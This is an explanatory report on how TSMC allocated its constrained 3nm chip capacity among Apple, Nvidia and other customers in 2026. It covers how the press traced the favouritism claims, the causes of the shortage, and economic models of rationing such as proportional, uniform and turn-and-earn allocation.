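# How TSMC shared out its scarce 3nm chip capacity among Apple, Nvidia and other customers in 2026

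## What was reported in March 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon rely on it. In 2026 its customers wanted more chips made with 3nm, one generation of its manufacturing technology, than its factories could produce, so TSMC had to decide which of them would get fewer. On 27 March 2026 the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported on how TSMC was deciding, in *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained*.

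DigiTimes attributed its account to "IC design houses", companies that design integrated circuits and pay a foundry to make them. According to these companies, demand for AI computing in large data centres was squeezing the supply of advanced chips, and by the end of the first quarter 3nm chips were the scarcest. Companies of this kind buy from TSMC, so each knows how much capacity it asked for and how much it got. But it mostly has to guess what TSMC promised other customers, and a buyer that got less than it wanted has some reason to suspect favouritism. The report is therefore good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence of the rule TSMC used to allocate capacity.

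The rest of the article is for subscribers only, and its other claims reached most readers second-hand. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, worked from a summary on the Chinese site TechWeb. It wrote that companies without enough 3nm capacity had grown reluctant to accept orders from their own customers, and that the fight for capacity had overtaken technology development as chipmakers' most pressing operating problem. Wccftech's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026) prints a short passage credited directly to DigiTimes. There, insufficient capacity "makes it difficult to win business", and procurement and allocation are "the biggest operational challenges at present". (An allocation is the share of a foundry's capacity that a customer gets for a given period.)

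These look like two translations of the same sentences. They differ on whether chip designers were turning orders away or failing to win them, but the difference is small in practice, because a designer with no wafers cannot promise a delivery date and loses the order either way. The comparison with technology development appears only in TechNode's version, and a summariser may have added it for effect.

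Other reporting also describes a shortage of 3nm capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis two weeks before the DigiTimes article, put 3nm wafers first among the bottlenecks. In August, DigiTimes's Chinese edition returned to the subject in *雲端AI晶片不只技術還要有搶產能本事* (2026), roughly "cloud AI chips take a knack for grabbing capacity as well as technology". Chip designers told DigiTimes that their customers now chose suppliers partly on whether those suppliers could reliably get enough capacity, as well as on technology and cost. There is disagreement about who got the 3nm capacity and why, but nobody seriously disputes that it was short.

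### How Apple and Nvidia entered the story

Wccftech, a hardware news site, published its version at 1:39 pm Eastern time on the same day. According to its headline, only "long-term, loyal" customers were getting priority, but its reporter, Muhammad Zuhair, wrote in the text that only such customers were receiving their products at all. The second claim is much stronger, because a company with low priority still gets some wafers, perhaps late and perhaps fewer than it wanted. DigiTimes's own headline supports the milder claim.

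DigiTimes's headline also named two groups, AI and core clients, but Wccftech's kept only core clients. The omission matters because the two categories can conflict. A start-up with a new AI chip is an AI customer but not a core client, while a phone-chip designer that has bought from TSMC for twenty years is the reverse. Zuhair did write later in the article that Intel and AMD, for their consumer products, received far less than the AI sector did.

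Zuhair wrote that manufacturers like Apple and Nvidia were "likely among the biggest beneficiaries" of the shortage, since they were dominant customers and left little room for competitors. He did not attribute this to DigiTimes, and it seems to be his own inference.

A blog post from the same week dropped the hedge. Code Mastery Centre's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Dilemma* (2026) said that, according to DigiTimes, only loyal customers had priority, "a dynamic that places Apple and Nvidia at the front of the queue". The second half of that sentence is the blogger's interpretation, though most readers will take it as DigiTimes's finding. The blog is a poor source on chips, but it shows how a guess in one article turns into a reported fact in the next.

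It is unclear from the public record whether DigiTimes itself named Apple and Nvidia as the customers TSMC favoured. The headline and opening sentence of its report name no customer, and neither does the passage Wccftech quoted from the body. TechNode's retelling names Amazon and Microsoft, but as buyers scrambling for capacity, without suggesting that TSMC favoured them. The subscriber text, in English or Chinese, could still name Apple and Nvidia. Until someone produces that passage, the claim that DigiTimes named them is unverified, and its earliest traceable source is Wccftech.

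DigiTimes could plausibly have written this. In December 2025, its article *Nvidia and Apple compete for TSMC capacity, targeting A16 and A14 nodes* (Chen and Chen) had already described the two companies as rivals for later generations of TSMC's technology. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who saw Nvidia and Apple still dominating TSMC's advanced capacity. But that article came half a year later and describes who held the most capacity, which may only reflect who ordered the most.

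Apple is also hard to describe simply as a beneficiary, because it may have done better than its rivals but did not get everything it wanted. In May 2026 DigiTimes itself published an analysis by Liu, *TSMC's 3nm crunch will keep Apple Mac supply constrained*, which attributed Apple's results for the quarter more to a lack of advanced chips than to a lack of buyers. *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, from the chip industry newsletter Culpium, also predicted that Apple would have to keep fighting for capacity over the next year or two.

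### Foundries, wafers and nodes

A factory for advanced chips costs many billions of dollars and loses money quickly when it stands idle, so most chip companies do not own one. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek are *fabless*, meaning they design and sell chips but have a foundry make them. The foundry fills its factories by pooling orders from many designers. TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first company to work only as a foundry. It sells no chips of its own, so it does not compete with its customers. Its choice of whom to supply attracts so much attention because those customers compete fiercely with one another. AI companies have little choice of supplier for the most advanced chips, since TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

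Foundries build chips on *wafers*, silicon discs 300 mm across, and then cut them apart. Capacity is measured in wafers per month. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports, from supply-chain figures, that TSMC's 3nm capacity had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 but still fell short of demand.

The number of chips a wafer yields depends heavily on their size. A common estimate for a wafer of diameter *d* and a chip of area *S* is π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*), which is the wafer's area divided by the chip's, less an allowance for incomplete chips around the edge. About 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, fit on the wafer. For chips of 800 square millimetres, typical of the largest AI chips, the number is about 65, and defects spoil a larger share of them. A thousand wafers can therefore become well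 over half a million phone processors or, at best, 65,000 large AI chips. Comparing customers by the number of chips they receive would be badly misleading, so the industry argues about wafers instead.

A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, comprising the machines, materials and design rules that together determine how small and efficient the transistors can be. Names such as "3nm" are labels, not measurements of transistor size. On TSMC's original 3nm process, the gates of neighbouring transistors sit about 45 nanometres apart. Samsung also sells a "3nm" process, but it uses a different kind of transistor, and a chip designed for one company's process cannot be made on the other's. TSMC's next node, 2nm, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025.

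### The 3nm family and what it goes into

TSMC's 3nm, or N3, is a family of related processes. The main versions are these:

| Version | Volume production | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| N3 (also N3B) | Late 2022 | The original process |
| N3E | Late 2023 | A revised process with slightly larger memory cells |
| N3P | Second half of 2024 | About 5% faster than N3E, or 5–10% less power at the same speed |
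| N3X | Second half of 2025 | About 5% faster again, at the price of much higher current leakage |

Another version, N3A, is for cars. TechNode's *Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia, AMD fully book TSMC's 3nm capacity until 2026* (2024) lists it with the four above, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News. A company can move an N3E design to N3P fairly cheaply because the two share design rules, but moving from the original N3 to N3E takes considerably more work. The versions run largely on the same kinds of machine, so an order for one competes with orders for the others, and people in the industry usually speak of 3nm capacity as a single pool. Most of that capacity is at the Fab 18 complex in southern Taiwan.

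The early users were makers of consumer devices. Apple put the original N3 into the iPhone 15 Pro in 2023 and then into its Mac processors, and Intel bought N3 wafers for parts of its laptop and desktop chips. Qualcomm and MediaTek followed with processors for expensive Android phones. AI accelerators, chips built to train or run AI models, arrived later. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 are both 3nm designs. By January 2026 three kinds of product had filled the existing lines, chipmakers told TechNode in *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects, encourages clients to consider 2nm* (2026): graphics processors for AI, custom chips for cloud data centres, and flagship phone processors. (The cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, operate very large data centres, and several now design chips of their own.)

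Even so, new uses for 3nm kept appearing. In July, TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026), a Taiwanese article on the spread of 3nm, listed a Qualcomm processor for Samsung's new folding phones and Tesla's AI5 chip, which is due in volume in mid-2027 and will go first into the Optimus humanoid robot. The node brought in about a quarter of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Chen's report on the company's earnings call, *TSMC revises advanced process and packaging strategy*.

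### From design to delivered chip

A chip company often commits to a node two or more years before it has anything to sell. Its engineers lay out the chip according to that node's design rules, so switching nodes later means redoing much of the work, and switching foundries means redoing more. The company sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called *tape-out*. The foundry makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto the wafer with light. It then runs test wafers, and the company checks the results and corrects faults before volume production begins.

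Capacity planning runs alongside the engineering work, and often well ahead of it. Customers give the foundry forecasts, the foundry plans its factories around them, and the two sides agree on volumes for coming quarters or years. AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Intel, MediaTek, Nvidia and Qualcomm were all queuing for 3nm capacity in June 2022, half a year before volume production started, according to sources at makers of factory equipment who spoke to DigiTimes. By June 2024, Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD had taken nearly all of it and the queue stretched into 2026, according to an Economic Daily News story relayed by TechNode. Tsai and Chen reported in *TSMC capacity crunch signals opportunity for Samsung's advanced nodes* that by January 2026 no 3nm capacity was free before the end of 2027.

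TSMC had committed many of its 3nm wafers for 2026 long before March, so a company that booked early and in volume would look like a favourite to one that came late. Latecomers also had fewer options by then. In January, TechNode's sources said that TSMC had temporarily stopped launching new 3nm projects and was directing customers who were still planning their products towards 2nm.

A wafer spends roughly three to four months in the factory and goes through many hundreds of steps. Its chips are then tested, cut apart and packaged. Packaging a phone processor is fairly routine, but a large AI accelerator needs *advanced packaging*, which joins several chips and stacks of memory into one unit. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, which carries data between processor and memory far faster than an ordinary circuit board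 could.

These packages have become very large. Their size is measured against the reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in a single exposure, which is a little over 800 square millimetres. In TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Zhang's *台积电法说会*, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that packages five times that area were in volume production and that versions nine and fourteen times that area were in development. Packaging lines are separate from wafer production and have their own queue, and in September Chen described CoWoS, 3nm and 2nm as all in short supply. A maker of AI accelerators with plenty of wafers still can't ship anything without packaging slots, a problem that makers of phone processors don't have.

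A fabless company sells its chips to its own customers, such as phone brands or cloud companies. Their orders are the "downstream" orders that chip designers had reportedly grown wary of accepting, because they would have been promising chips they did not have the wafers to make. Some designers changed their product plans as a result.

### The question

There are three accounts of how TSMC chose which customers to supply. The first, popularised by Wccftech, is that long-standing customers came first. The second is TSMC's own. Chen's *TSMC chairman C.C. Wei denies customer favoritism regarding tight 1Q26 capacity* reports that Wei denied any favouritism three weeks after the DigiTimes report. The third, based on the other half of DigiTimes's headline, is that TSMC put AI chips first, whoever ordered them.

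## Why 3nm capacity ran short

For its first few years, TSMC's 3nm process was used mainly for phone and PC chips. In 2025 and 2026, almost every major designer of AI accelerators moved to it too, while the phone and PC companies were still using it, and TSMC had not built enough capacity for both. A new factory takes years to build, so in 2026 TSMC could increase 3nm output only in its existing buildings.

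### AI accelerators arrive together

Designers of AI accelerators usually adopt a new node after phone companies do. Defects ruin a larger share of large chips like theirs, so they wait until the foundry has the process under control. They had another reason to wait with the original version of 3nm, which, according to Chiam and colleagues, had yield problems (too few of the chips on each wafer worked) and cost too much for the improvement it offered. Wider adoption began with N3E, a cheaper version.

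The accelerator companies moved to 3nm at about the same time, once the node had matured. The table is based on Chiam and colleagues' March 2026 account.

| Designer | Accelerator | Move to 3nm |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7, then v8 | v7 in production during 2025; v8 starts in 2026 and stays on 3nm |
| AMD | MI350X, then MI400 | MI350X already on 3nm; MI400 has its computing tiles on 2nm and other tiles on 3nm |
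| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | Replaces Blackwell, a 5nm-family chip; output grows through 2026 |
| Meta | MTIA | Also moving to 3nm, in much smaller volumes |

Nvidia's switch from Blackwell to Rubin added the most demand, although Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026.

Demand for accelerators also raised demand for other 3nm chips. Nvidia pairs Rubin with its own 3nm server processor, Vera. The switches that carry data between accelerators, including Nvidia's NVLink 6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, are also 3nm designs, as are some of the chips that drive the optical cables. Wei mentioned in April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that the bottom layer of some AI memory stacks now uses 3nm too. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor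 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, need more ordinary server processors alongside the accelerators. Almost all the companies designing those processors are TSMC customers.

In March, buyers showed no sign of cutting back. Forecasts of Google's capital spending for 2026 had roughly doubled, and rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Chiam and colleagues had asked every specialist AI cloud provider they knew for a small cluster, but all capacity was taken. They estimated that AI chips of all kinds would use just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026.

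TSMC ran short of 3nm capacity even though it was selling much more 3nm than before. The node provided 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 30% in the second and, according to Zhang's transcript of the October call, 33% in the third. TSMC's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period, so 3nm sales must have grown by roughly 70% in half a year. Higher prices and the yearly build-up for new phones may explain part of that growth.

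The timing of 2nm made the shortage worse. By the time a node is used for large chips, many of its early users have normally started moving to the next one. But 2nm brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third, so few phone and PC chips had moved from 3nm to 2nm when the accelerators arrived.

### Why TSMC could not quickly build more

Wei explained in April that TSMC sets a target capacity for each node and has historically stopped adding capacity once it reaches that target. TSMC gives the newest node priority for land in Taiwan, because production at that node requires close work with the company's researchers. In 2026 that node was 2nm, which TSMC was expanding in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Stopping at the target makes sense if customers move to newer nodes roughly on schedule, because a factory built late in a node's life has fewer good years ahead of it.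 The practice suited 3nm badly because the biggest wave of demand arrived more than two years after volume production began.

TSMC has now made an exception for 3nm, but the extra capacity will take time. Chipmaking machines need a cleanroom, a hall where filters keep the air almost free of dust. In March, Chiam and colleagues identified cleanroom space as the constraint and expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, quotes Wei as saying in January that a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build.

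Even after a fab building is finished, it takes a long time to start producing chips in volume. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but in October it was still installing machines there and didn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. In January, Wei estimated that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

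Capacity in 2026 therefore depended mostly on what TSMC had spent several years earlier. Its annual accounts show a rise, a dip and then a steep climb:

| Year | Capital spending, US$ billion |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 30 |
| 2022 | about 36 |
| 2023 | about 30 |
| 2024 | about 30 |
| 2025 | about 41 |
| 2026 | 60–64 (budget as of October) |

In January, TSMC planned a 2026 capital budget of $52–56 billion. In April it expected to spend near the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion. It kept that range in October even though it raised its sales forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Advanced processes get 70–80% of the budget, and advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together get 10–20%.

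A bigger budget does not buy proportionally more capacity. Asked in July why the budget had risen, Wei named customer demand first and inflation second, since TSMC was paying more for its machines. TSMC spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters, a total of $40.6 billion, so it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of the range. This alone isn't evidence that machines were arriving late, because large payments may fall late in the year.

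### Stratechery's argument about risk

Stratechery argued in January that TSMC's cautious spending explains the shortage and pushed risk onto its customers. Cloud companies began to spend enormous sums on data centres after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but TSMC's spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. The article concluded that because a fab takes years to produce anything, TSMC's scepticism in those years left the industry short of chips later.

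TSMC had good reason to be careful. If it built for a boom that then collapsed, it would have to keep writing off the cost of idle factories and might have to accept low prices for years. Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. He had spent months asking his customers and their customers about it, because investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster".

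But building too little is also costly, and Stratechery's main point is that other companies bear most of that cost. TSMC takes the loss itself if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, the cloud companies miss far more sales than it does, because they can't sell computing they don't have. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had recently told investors that demand for their AI services exceeded supply, and Meta had said much the same about its own need for computing. Wei said cloud companies had told him to worry less about electricity and more about chips, because the shortage of TSMC's chips was holding them back.

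On this view, asking TSMC to expand is unlikely to work, because it has already declined the risk of doing so. TSMC would invest more only if it feared losing business to Samsung or Intel. Those two need large customers to become serious rivals, but the companies that would gain most from the competition are reluctant to go first, because switching is slow and may give worse results.

The dates fit this argument well, but it explains a general shortage of advanced chips better than a shortage of 3nm in particular. If TSMC had spent more in 2023 and 2024, it would, by its usual practice, have put much of the money into 2nm rather than 3nm, which was approaching its target. TSMC doubted the AI boom and also failed to foresee that so many accelerators would need 3nm at once, and a bigger budget alone would not have fixed the second mistake.

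TSMC raised its budget after the article appeared. Stratechery calculated that the January budget meant growth of 32% at the midpoint, and the July budget raises that to about 50%. Some of Wei's later remarks also suggest that he was watching competitors. In October, according to Zhang's transcript, he said that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others. He also said that it was assessing sites in Texas and was in talks about using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. The article predicted roughly this response to competition, but rising orders would have had the same effect, and orders are the reason Wei gave.

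### Getting more wafers from old and new fabs

Until new buildings were ready, TSMC had to get more from the existing ones, and Wei had said in January that productivity would be the focus for 2026 and 2027. TSMC was converting machines from 5nm to 3nm in Tainan, the site of Fab 18. Older lines can handle some of the steps in the 3nm process, so TSMC also moved certain layers to other fabs, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected the 3nm lines to run at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because a line's official capacity is a planning figure that engineers can sometimes exceed.

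Converting 5nm equipment to 3nm leaves less capacity for 5nm chips. TSMC makes Blackwell on a 5nm-family process, so a machine it converts for Rubin is no longer available for Blackwell, which Nvidia was still selling in larger numbers. The 5nm share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter to 28% in the third, but 5nm sales stayed about level at roughly $13 billion a quarter because total revenue grew.

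TSMC doesn't publish monthly capacity for each node, so the available figures are outside estimates. TechNode's second-quarter estimate of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month would equal 1.9 to 2.1 million a year. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone companies would use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026, a little over a fifth of that total. They also expected all non-AI chips, including those for phones, to take about 40% of 3nm capacity. If both estimates are right, PC processors and other non-AI chips would use another 330,000 to 400,000 wafers, not far short of the number used for phones. That is possible, but it does not confirm TechNode's monthly range.

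New fabs are the larger remedy. In April TSMC announced 3nm production at three of them, and in October it added a fourth and brought Arizona forward slightly:

| Fab | Start of volume production, as of April 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Further fab in Tainan | Not yet planned | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
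| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |

The October dates come from Zhang's transcript. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, a briefing for The Information, Qianer Liu also reported the extra Tainan fab and took the decision to build it as a sign that TSMC expected strong AI demand to last for years. None of these fabs could supply wafers in 2026. TSMC had already planned the Arizona and Japan buildings as second fabs at their sites, and had meant the Japanese one for something other than 3nm.

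### How big the gap was, and how long it might last

TSMC has never given a figure for the shortfall. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above TSMC's supply, and he asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap", which could mean more than 50%. Customers' requests may also overstate demand, because buyers have reasons to ask for more than they need. Wei said on the same call that he did not take the sum of their forecasts at face value.

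Growth rates discussed on the same call help explain why the gap did not close. An analyst from Goldman Sachs recalled a TSMC chart showing combined 3nm and 5nm capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. In January, TSMC had forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow 55% to 60% a year over five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since capacity is measured in wafers and revenue in dollars, and some of the accelerators will move to 2nm. Still, it would be hard for capacity to keep up with demand given a difference that large. By July, Wei considered both figures too low.

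TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, became less hopeful during 2026 about how long the shortage would last. In January he hoped that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. In June he told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). By October customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink (the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*, roughly "TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record").

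### Wafers or packaging

Accelerator companies were short of both wafers and advanced packaging, and sources disagree about which was scarcer. In March, Chiam and colleagues said clearly that wafers were. They saw CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method, as tight but easing, and pointed out that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. Customers could also turn to other packaging suppliers. ASE and Amkor could take on some of the work, and versions of Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were starting to use EMIB, a competing method from Intel.

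In July Wei said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's method because TSMC would still sell the wafers that Intel packaged. He was answering a question about a competitor, so he had a reason to sound relaxed about losing packaging work. His admission that TSMC's own packaging was holding customers back still deserves some weight, because it is not an obvious way to play down a rival.

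Both accounts may have been right when they were given. TSMC's 3nm sales rose sharply between March and July, and more accelerator wafers would have put more pressure on the packaging lines. When an analyst asked how TSMC divides its budget, Wei said the bottleneck is sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging, and the company directs money to whichever it is. Chip testers had also become scarce.

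How TSMC could sensibly ration 3nm depends partly on whether packaging is a tighter limit than wafer supply. If it is, an extra thousand wafers for an accelerator company may only lengthen its queue for CoWoS packaging, while the same wafers could become phone processors and ship within weeks. TSMC would then have less reason to take wafers away from phones, even if it wanted to put AI first.

### The shortage of chipmaking machines

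TSMC's statements about its suppliers changed during 2026. In April, Wei said the company was trying hard to get machines delivered sooner. At the time of the annual meeting in June, he listed equipment as a bottleneck, along with power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). He also told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

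In July, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that the company planned well ahead with its toolmakers and so foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October he again said that TSMC planned ahead, but he conceded that the supply of machines was tight. In Zhang's transcript, Huang's prepared remarks for October no longer include the assurance about bottlenecks.

On 4 December TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, in front of President Trump and the heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Wei joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to give them, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied from the stage that she couldn't leave without asking for some. The Chinese news site ifeng described the exchange in *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026; roughly, "TSMC breaks ground on its fifth American fab"), citing CNBC, the Associated Press and Reuters.

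The evidence that Wei went on to blame the toolmakers is weaker. In *Remember his face*, published by the hardware site Tom's Hardware, Shilov (2026) reported that Wei put the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials on the spot and named a shortage of machines as the root cause. A few hours later, HardverFokusz.hu made the same claim in *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), roughly "TSMC has run out of free capacity". The Hungarian site may well have taken it from Tom's Hardware, so it adds little confirmation. Wei probably said something like this, given what he and Huang had said since June, but he was joking in front of an audience, and his exact wording is uncertain.

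Even if the remark was serious, it would not contradict what Huang said in July. He was talking about the expansion TSMC had already planned, and the fab dates have held or moved earlier since then. A company can receive every machine it ordered on time and still be unable to get more when it decides its plan was too small. Blaming toolmakers also ignores that TSMC decided how many machines to order in 2023 and 2024, and that cleanroom space was the tighter limit in March.

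TSMC may not be able to get more chipmaking machines quickly. ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, according to HardverFokusz.hu. In October 2026 it warned that its planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, when TSMC's new 3nm fabs are due to open.

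## Ways to share out wafers when orders exceed supply

TSMC could not make many more 3nm wafers in 2026, so it had to bring its customers' orders down to what it could make. A seller can do this by raising its price until buyers want no more than it can supply. If it charges less than that, it has to *ration*, using some other rule to decide who gets how much. Customers care a great deal about the rule because, at the lower price, a wafer is worth more to them than they pay.

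### Four rules and an example

Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers and has three customers. Company A orders 70, B orders 50 and C orders 80, a total of 200. In the previous period A bought 60, B bought 30 and C, a newcomer, bought 10.

The foundry could fill orders *in proportion*, giving every customer the same fraction of what they asked for, which here is half. It could divide its capacity in the ratio of customers' *past purchases*. Or it could rank the chips by *value* per wafer, fill the top order completely and move down the list until it runs out of wafers. In this example, C's chips rank first and A's second.

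| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Bought before | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Receives, in proportion to orders | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Receives, by past purchases | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Receives, by value | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The foundry could also raise the *price* until the three companies want only 100 wafers between them. If C can pay most per wafer and B least, B drops out, A cuts its order to 20 and the split is the same as under the value rule. But the foundry earns more, and it doesn't have to judge whose chips are worth most. In practice every company makes more profit on some products than on others, so a higher price would probably make all three give up their least profitable ones.

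C receives an eighth of its order if the foundry allocates wafers by past purchases, and the full order if it allocates them by value. An outsider who knew what each customer had ordered and received could therefore often work out which rule a foundry was using, but TSMC publishes neither figure. TSMC may also mix rules, or apply them only to the wafers left over after early bookings, and there were few of those by 2026.

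### Inflated orders

Customers can exploit the proportional rule by ordering more than they need. If C orders 160 wafers instead of 80, total orders rise to 280 and C receives about 57 wafers instead of 40, while A falls to 25 and B to about 18. C would have to order 480 to get the full 80 it needs. A and B can do the same. If all three double their orders, they end up with 35, 25 and 40 again, but the foundry now has orders for 400 wafers when its customers need 200, and it could easily build a factory to meet demand that does not exist.

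Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang proved in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that rational buyers inflate their orders, even when they have to pay for what they can't sell. In their model, one manufacturer supplies identical shops and uses the proportional rule in a shortage. The shops must order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. A shop loses *p* for each unit of demand it cannot meet and *h* for each unit left over. With unlimited supply, it would order the quantity *z* for which the probability that demand is at most *z* equals *p*/(*p* + *h*).

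At that quantity, the expected gain from one more unit equals the expected loss, so a shop that orders slightly more than *z* loses almost nothing if supply is ample. If supply is short, every shop gets less than *z*, and a shop that ordered more gets a bigger share. Every shop therefore orders more than *z* as long as a shortage is possible.

Shops inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, which makes orders swing more widely than sales. The swings grow with each layer of buyers, a pattern known as the *bullwhip effect*. The 3nm business has such layers, and both cloud companies and the chip designers that supply them may ask for more than they need. Wei's distrust of his customers' combined forecasts suggests that he allowed for this.

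Lee and colleagues proposed several remedies. A supplier can share out scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with cars and Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard did with fast-selling products. It can tell buyers how much it can produce, which reassures them when they wrongly fear a shortage but does little in a real one. It can also limit how much buyers may change their orders. Under one common contract, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the amount in its final forecast.

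Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, then at Duke University, looked for rules that would make buyers order honestly. Their paper *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) assumes that only the buyers know how much they need and that everyone knows the supplier's rule in advance. Many rules then encourage buyers to inflate their orders, but some lead them to order exactly what they need. Cachon and Lariviere found that none of these honest rules maximises the buyers' combined profits, and that a supplier may build less capacity under an honest rule than under one that buyers can manipulate. Switching to an honest rule can even leave the supplier and all its buyers worse off.

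*Uniform allocation* is one of the rules that give buyers no reason to inflate their orders. The supplier divides its capacity equally, and if a buyer needs less than an equal share, the others split the remainder. A, B and C would get about 33 wafers each, and C would gain nothing by ordering 160. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere showed that the only equilibrium under this rule is for every buyer to order what it needs. In an equilibrium, no buyer could do better by changing its order alone. The proportional rule may have no equilibrium, and a buyer can then justify any order above its real needs.

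People are less honest than the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments in Amsterdam and Tilburg, described by the Zaragoza Logistics Center (ZLC), participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule, compared with less than 10% under the proportional rule. More than half the orders under the uniform rule were still wrong, even though no one could gain by misstating them.

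TSMC could hardly use uniform allocation, which would fill every small customer's order in full and make the largest customers absorb the whole shortage. *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition* (Cho and Tang, 2014) also cites a finding that the rule no longer prevents inflated orders when two buyers compete in the same market. This is probably because each buyer then benefits from keeping supplies away from the other.

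### Rewarding past purchases

If wafers are allocated by past purchases, C cannot change what it bought last year, but it can buy more this year if it expects a shortage next year. US car makers have long used such a system, called *turn-and-earn*, in which a dealer earns one car in the next period for each one it sells ("turns") in this period. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) analyses how the system changes dealers' behaviour.

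Their model has one supplier, two dealers and two periods. The supplier's price and capacity stay fixed, and the dealers serve different areas, so they compete for cars but not for customers. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. Before the second period, the supplier reserves cars for the dealer who sold more in the first, one for each extra car that dealer sold, and splits the rest equally between the two.

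If the supplier has enough capacity for low demand but not for high demand, both dealers sell more in the slow period than they otherwise would. The model gives a simple formula for how much more:

extra sales per dealer = ¼ × (probability of high demand) × (shortage if demand is high)

The formula holds until the supplier runs out of cars in the slow period. Both dealers sell extra cars at a lower profit, so each ends up with the share it would have had anyway, and the supplier uses capacity that would otherwise have been idle.

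Dealers can still benefit from turn-and-earn if the supplier accounts for their behaviour when it sets its price and capacity. Cachon and Lariviere calculated the results for 36 such cases. Turn-and-earn raised the supplier's profit by more than 10% in ten of them. In four, the dealers also earned more, because the supplier built more capacity or charged less. In three, the supplier and dealers together earned less than they would have if the supplier had ignored past sales.

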